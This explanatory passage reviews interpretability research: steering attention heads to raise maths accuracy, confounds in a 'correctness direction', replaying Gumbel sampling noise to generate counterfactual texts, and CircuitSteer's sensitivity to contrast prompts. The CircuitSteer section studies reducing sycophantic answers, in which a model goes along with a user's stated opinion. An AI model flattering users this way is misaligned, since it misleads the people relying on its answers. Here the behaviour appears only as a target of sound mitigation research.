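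This calculation leaves out how later layers process the head's output, so scores from different depths aren't comparable. The researchers consider only a band of late layers and steer the eight highest-scoring heads in it. They choose the band and the steering strength on a separate set of problems, then test on new ones. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets.

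| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Asked to reason in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% (93) | 83.7% (143) | 83.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 76.2% (68) | 89.8% (138) | 92.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 49.4% (67) | 88.0% (140) | 96.1% |

These gains average 23 percentage points, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 16. The same heads and directions also raised accuracy on altered versions of the GSM8K problems, from 60.4% to 71.1% for Llama. On harder competition problems, with heads chosen on another maths dataset, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 49.1%, but Llama's rose only from 21.5% to 22.7%.

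Selecting the heads whose outputs best distinguished right from wrong answers worked much worse. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, steering those heads lowered Llama's accuracy from 42.4% to 23.6%.

The researchers also tested whether the choice of heads and the choice of direction both matter. Llama solved 40.8% of the MATH-500 problems without steering and 45.0% with it. Steering random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and steering the selected heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. Llama solved only about 20 more problems with the selected heads steered than with random ones.

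The evidence for the direction is stronger. Steering Llama along it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 65.0% to 82.9%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 46.8%.

### What else separates right answers from wrong ones?

The "correctness direction" is named for how the researchers found it, and it may not represent correctness. The right and wrong answers come from different problems, which can differ in length, topic and difficulty. Averaging removes these differences only if both groups have the same mix of these traits. For GSM8K, the researchers used 800 right and 800 wrong answers, but the problems in one group could still be harder than those in the other.

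A likely explanation is that the direction makes the model show its working. The models are told to answer directly, and Qwen3 is explicitly told not to show any working. A response that opens with "To find the total" has started a calculation anyway, which makes it more likely to be right. Steering also makes responses longer, and Dutta and colleagues describe the steered model as deriving an answer instead of stating one. A simple control would be to start the response with the word "To" without changing the activations. If accuracy rose as much as it does with steering, the heads would matter mainly because they produce that opening.

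The steering is also very strong. α is measured in standard deviations, and the settings reported for two of the models move each selected head's output by about 16 standard deviations in one and 26 in the other. Natural outputs almost never vary that much, so, as with steering towards verse, successful steering doesn't show that these heads normally determine the answer.

COMPASS can't directly compare several attempts at the same problem, although doing so would hold topic and difficulty fixed. The attempts have identical activations at the end of the prompt and differ only within the responses, once the model starts sampling tokens.

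Researchers can look for a more closely matched pair of prompts by resampling the model's reasoning. They need two continuations of the same text that begin with different sentences and lead to different answers. They then run the model twice on the shared text, adding one of the two sentences each time, followed by the same closing words (such as "Therefore, the final answer is"). The two runs differ in only one sentence, and patching at the closing words doesn't require the tokens of the two sentences to align. However, that sentence may combine a new plan with a new calculation, and the pair can't separate their effects. The model may also be unable to answer so early in its reasoning.

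This also requires a way to sort right answers from wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues leave proofs and other open-ended tasks, which are harder to grade, to future work.

### Replaying the random draws

A model that samples its words will write a different poem each time, even with a perfect pair of prompts. If a patched run produces a new poem, the difference may come from the patch or from the sampling. Always choosing the most likely token would remove this randomness, but the result would apply only to the one text the model writes that way.

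Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, ask what a particular text would have been if the model had been different and the random draws the same. They separate the model's calculation from the randomness with the Gumbel-max trick:

$$w_t = \arg\max_w \big[\ell_t(w) + u_t(w)\big], \qquad u_t(w) = -\ln(-\ln r_t(w))$$

At each position, every possible token has a logit ℓ and its own noise value u, which is computed from a random number between 0 and 1. The model outputs the token with the highest ℓ + u. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so this procedure selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it.

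Suppose the next word of a poem can be "calm", "storm" or "night", and an intervention raises the logit of "night" by 1 or by 2.

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Total, "night" raised by 1 | Total, "night" raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| storm | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| night | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The model originally writes "storm". With the same noise, the weaker intervention leaves the word unchanged and the stronger one changes it to "night".

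Independent samples would obscure the intervention's effect. With these logits, two independent draws from the same model give different words 61% of the time, and this rises only to 66% if one draw comes from the model with the weaker intervention. With the same noise in both runs, the word never changes without an intervention and changes 20% of the time with the weaker one.

If the researcher generates both texts, reusing the noise is simple. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this to study how changes to the text a model is given alter its output. Ravfogel and colleagues also handle existing texts whose noise nobody recorded. At each position, they draw noise values that could have produced the observed token:

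1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution centred on the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits, which is 2.68 in the example.
2. Draw a total for every other token, allowing only values below the winning one.
3. Subtract each token's logit to get its noise.

If "storm" is the observed word, the totals might be 2.6 for "storm", 2.2 for "calm" and 1.3 for "night", which gives the noise in the table. Other totals would also fit this observation, so repeating the procedure gives a range of possible counterfactual texts.

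### How much an edit changes a text

Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects. One intervention edited the weights of GPT-2 XL so that the model would place the Louvre in Rome. They had the original model continue the openings of 500 Wikipedia sentences with no particular connection to the Louvre, then replayed the noise in the edited model. An edit that affected only what the model wrote about the Louvre should have left nearly all of these texts unchanged.

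The normalised edit distance is roughly the share of the text that has to change to turn one version into the other. It was 10 to 15% for the Louvre edit and for a similar edit that moved koalas to New Zealand. The other interventions, including steering and instruction tuning, changed the texts more.

For 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions moved it to Rome and the rest kept it in Paris. The edited model would probably write "Rome" more often in a fresh text, because the researchers inferred the noise from sentences in which the original model had written "Paris", and that noise tends to make "Paris" more likely.

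Other details often changed along with the city. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. The edit may have altered these details directly, or the model may have adapted them to Rome after writing the city's name. Replaying the noise can't show which happened, because each new word changes the context for every later word. Each noise draw is also tied to a position in the text, so if the new text gains a word, the draws after it no longer line up with the same parts of the sentence.

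The counterfactual text also depends on the assumed sampling method. A program could instead lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick the word where a random number falls. In the example, "calm" originally covers 0 to 0.51 and "storm" 0.51 to 0.81. After the weaker intervention, "calm" covers 0 to 0.38 and "storm" 0.38 to 0.62. With a random number of 0.45, the word changes from "calm" to "storm", even though the intervention made "storm" less likely.

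The Gumbel-max trick rules this out, because the word can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to the original word's. Other sampling schemes share this property but can give different counterfactuals, so a claim about what a text "would have been" depends on the scheme.

Replaying the noise would help patching experiments most when effects are small. For example, Jacopin couldn't rule out chance as the cause of a small rise in new rhymes after patching. Using the same noise in the patched and unpatched runs would pair each patched line with an unpatched one, so the researcher could count how many lines gained or lost the rhyme.

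### How close does the contrast have to be?

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tested what happens when the comparison prompts are less closely matched. Their method uses sparse autoencoders at several layers of a model. It connects two features from neighbouring autoencoders if they are active on the same prompt and their directions are similar. A connection, or edge, belongs to the circuit if it appears more often in prompts that show a behaviour (D₊) than in contrasting ones (D₋):

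$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{edge} \mid D_+) - P(\text{edge} \mid D_-)$$

The method keeps the 30 most specific edges, averages the directions of their features at each layer, and steers the model with the resulting vectors. The researchers acknowledge that an edge is only a candidate causal connection, since two features being active together doesn't show that one influences the other.

The sensitivity test, run on Gemma 2 2B, kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the contrasting ones. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 30 edges each and share four, their overlap is 4/56, or about 0.07.

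| Contrasting prompts | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The reductions are in the average probability of toxic text or of the sycophantic answer. For toxicity, steering still worked when almost all the edges were different. The steering vectors had changed less, with a cosine similarity of 0.60 to the originals, probably because different features can have similar directions. Here too, successful steering doesn't confirm that the method found the right circuit, or even a stable one.

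For sycophancy, the method failed completely when unrelated text served as the contrast. The target prompts are multiple-choice questions from a user who has stated an opinion, and the researchers explain that a contrast without the multiple-choice format can't isolate sycophancy. Anything specific to multiple-choice questions then looks specific to sycophancy too.

However, format can't explain the second row, because the new sycophancy prompts came from the same source. The reduction still fell to 0.014, below the 0.02 that the researchers treat as the smallest meaningful effect. In a separate check with two new random splits of the target and contrasting prompts, the reduction averaged 0.073. The method may depend on which questions serve as the contrast, but with so few repetitions it is hard to tell how much.

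Toxicity often shows in single words that ordinary text mostly lacks, so even a loosely matched comparison reveals it. Sycophancy depends on how an answer relates to the user's opinion, so the comparison has to keep the same question and format and change little besides that relationship. By the same reasoning, unrelated prose might be an adequate comparison for finding features for verse, but not for finding those for a planned rhyme. A researcher can check this by repeating the search with a second set of contrasting prompts and comparing the resulting circuits as well as how well they steer the model.
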